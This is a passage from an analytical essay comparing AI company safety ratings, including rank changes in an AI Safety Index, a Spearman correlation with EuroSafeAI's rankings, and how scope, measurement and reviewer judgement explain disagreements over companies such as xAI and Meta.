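| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | 2 → 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | 3 → 3 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 4 → 7 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | 5 → 5 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 6 → 4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | 7 → 8 |
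| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | 8 → 6 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | – → 9 |

Changes in rank are a poor guide to how much each company's score changed. DeepSeek's score fell slightly more than xAI's, but DeepSeek lost one place while xAI lost three. Alibaba gained two places even though its score fell. Meta's score rose, but it would have come fourth even with its December score of 1.10, because the four companies that had been close to it all fell below 1.10.

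xAI's loss of 0.52 points is nearly three times the whole December range from fourth to eighth, so small gaps don't explain it. New incidents can't explain much of it either. xAI had only 0.57 points in Current Harms to begin with, so losing all of them would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.10.

More of the fall came from Information Sharing, where xAI went from C to D, and Governance and Accountability, where it went from D to F. The July report gives domain results only as letters, but if each letter covers the same range of scores as in December, these two domains account for between 0.23 and 0.40 of the 0.52 points. xAI answered the institute's survey in December, describing who handled whistleblowing and how the company protected people who reported problems, but it didn't answer in July. Part of its fall may therefore reflect less disclosure rather than worse practice.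 Meta answered in July but not in December, and its grade for Information Sharing rose from D- to D+.

The survey can't explain DeepSeek's fall, since DeepSeek didn't answer it for either edition. Its governance grade went from D to F, although in both editions the reviewers had little or no evidence of a whistleblowing policy. The lower grade seems to reflect a stricter standard more than new evidence. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman had also left the panel, and Robert Trager had joined.

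The new indicators probably had a smaller effect on the ranking. Both belong to Current Harms, where Z.ai rose from D to C- and Alibaba from D+ to C-, while Meta fell from D+ to D-. If anything, the changes in that domain worked against Meta's rise.

Six reviewers served on both panels. To separate changes in the companies from changes in the panel, the institute could publish how those six reviewers' average grades changed. It could also ask the new panel to regrade some of the December evidence without seeing the old grades.

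### Comparing two orders

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* ranks the same nine developers by how their models behave in tests. Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The calculation starts with the difference *d* between each developer's positions in the two rankings.

| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | EuroSafeAI, September 2026 | *d* | *d*² |
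|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 7 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 30. With *n* = 9 developers, the correlation is

1 − (6 × 30) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 180/720 = 0.75

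Two unrelated rankings of nine developers would agree this closely only about 1% of the time. Near-ties have little effect on the correlation. Swapping xAI and Z.ai, which are 0.3 points apart in EuroSafeAI's index, raises it to 0.78, and swapping Z.ai and Alibaba in the AI Safety Index lowers it to 0.72.

But the agreement comes from the top and bottom of the list. Both indices rank Anthropic and OpenAI first and second, and DeepSeek and Mistral eighth and ninth. For the five developers in between, the correlation is −0.5, and the two indices order seven of the ten possible pairs differently, including Meta and Alibaba.

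The correlation also depends on the edition. For the eight companies in both editions of the AI Safety Index, the December order has a correlation of 0.86 with EuroSafeAI's order, while the July order has a correlation of 0.64, even though the July edition is closer in time to EuroSafeAI's ranking. The main reason is that xAI was still fourth in December. With so few developers, one company's move can change the correlation substantially.

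### Scope, measurement and weight

Economists have studied similar disagreements in ratings of companies' environmental and social records. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The study divided the disagreement into three parts:

- *Scope* (38%): the agencies rate different subjects. One might include lobbying while another leaves it out.
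- *Measurement* (56%): the agencies rate the same subject differently. One might judge working conditions by staff turnover and another by lawsuits.
- *Weight* (6%): the agencies disagree about how much each subject should count.

Nobody has calculated these shares for AI indices, but the same distinction helps to explain the disagreements over Meta and xAI.

The two indices differ on Meta mainly because the AI Safety Index gives it credit for a published safety framework and for its risk assessments, neither of which EuroSafeAI covers. In Current Harms, the domain that includes tests of models, Meta has a D- and ties for sixth place, close to its seventh place in EuroSafeAI's index. The correlation between the Current Harms grades and EuroSafeAI's overall order is 0.64 with xAI included and 0.93 without it.

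xAI's case involves both scope and measurement. It has an F in Current Harms, partly because of the reported sexual images, which fall outside the four risks that EuroSafeAI covers. The two indices also used different tests and models. In December the Future of Life Institute found that xAI did exceptionally badly on a Stanford safety benchmark, using Grok 4 as its flagship model. EuroSafeAI tested the later Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. xAI also has an F for governance and another for existential safety, which aren't properties of a model's answers. Its current models could refuse dangerous requests fairly well while the company has weak oversight, so both rankings could be right about what they measure.

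Two ratings of the same subject can also disagree because of how they measure it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria in four areas: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain, but the institute's panel assigns its own grades.

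| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | AI Safety Index, Safety Frameworks, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.65 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.55 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.62 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.45 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.50 |

The institute's panel put Google DeepMind just behind OpenAI and well ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Google DeepMind 13 points behind OpenAI and one point behind Meta. Different weights for the four areas can't explain the gap with OpenAI, because OpenAI scores at least seven points higher in every area. The two groups must have judged the frameworks themselves differently.

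Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores for discretionary wording, and Google DeepMind's framework relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They credited Meta for describing specific threat scenarios and planning to monitor models after release. The institute's reviewers praised Google DeepMind for adding manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers. Stelling and colleagues argue that their ratings and the AI Safety Index complement each other because they measure different things. The overall scores do, but the scores compared here differ much less in what they measure, because both groups rated the same kind of document under the same four headings.

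Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is also fragile. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising Google DeepMind from 25% to 50% on three of them would add 1.2 points and put it ahead. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about the boundaries between levels. They publish all 780 scores with quotations and reasons, so Google DeepMind could identify any it disputes. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose, and readers can check G42's scores too.

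The order of Anthropic and OpenAI depends on how the areas are weighted. Anthropic leads by one point because it scores 49% for risk governance, compared with OpenAI's 35%. Without that area, OpenAI would lead 33% to 29%. A high score also wouldn't prove that a company keeps its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation it had committed to publish.

Ratings of transparency differ in scope as well. In the 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, xAI tied for last with 14 points out of 100, below Meta. In the December 2025 AI Safety Index, xAI scored 2.20 for Information Sharing and Meta came last with 0.85. The Stanford index measures what companies disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. The Information Sharing domain also covers policy positions, and reviewers marked Meta down because it lobbied against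 AI laws and its leaders dismissed existential risk. The Information Sharing grade is therefore not useful for finding out what data a model was trained on.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a rater effect, in which an agency with a favourable view of a company overall tended to rate it higher in individual categories. The same could happen when a reviewer grades Anthropic or xAI in several domains. In December Anthropic had the highest score in all six domains, which could mean that it was better in each of them or that its reputation helped. Individual reviewers' grades would allow a partial test, by showing whether those who grade a company higher than their colleagues do in one domain also grade it higher in others.

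### The institute's defence of its method

The Future of Life Institute argues that discretionary weights let experts emphasise what they consider most critical. It gives reviewers absolute standards instead of asking them to rank the companies. It chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and publishes the evidence they read. It kept 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous edition so readers could follow each company over time.

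The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't distinguish poor safety practice from poor disclosure. It calls benchmark results a floor because they miss harms that are hard to count. It also acknowledges that letting experts choose their own weights makes it harder to grade every company consistently.

This is a good defence of expert judgement. Fixed weights would be easier to check, but someone would still have to choose them. Experts can also respond to a new kind of harm before anyone has designed an indicator for it, as they did with the ChatGPT cases in December.

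The institute could keep individual grades confidential and still show how much its reviewers disagree. Confidentiality may make reviewers more candid, especially if they work with the companies or hope to. With only three people grading some domains, even anonymous grades might reveal who gave them. But the institute could publish the highest and lowest grade for each company in each domain without naming anyone. Readers would then know whether xAI's reviewers all gave it about a D for Safety Frameworks, or whether their grades ranged from C to F.
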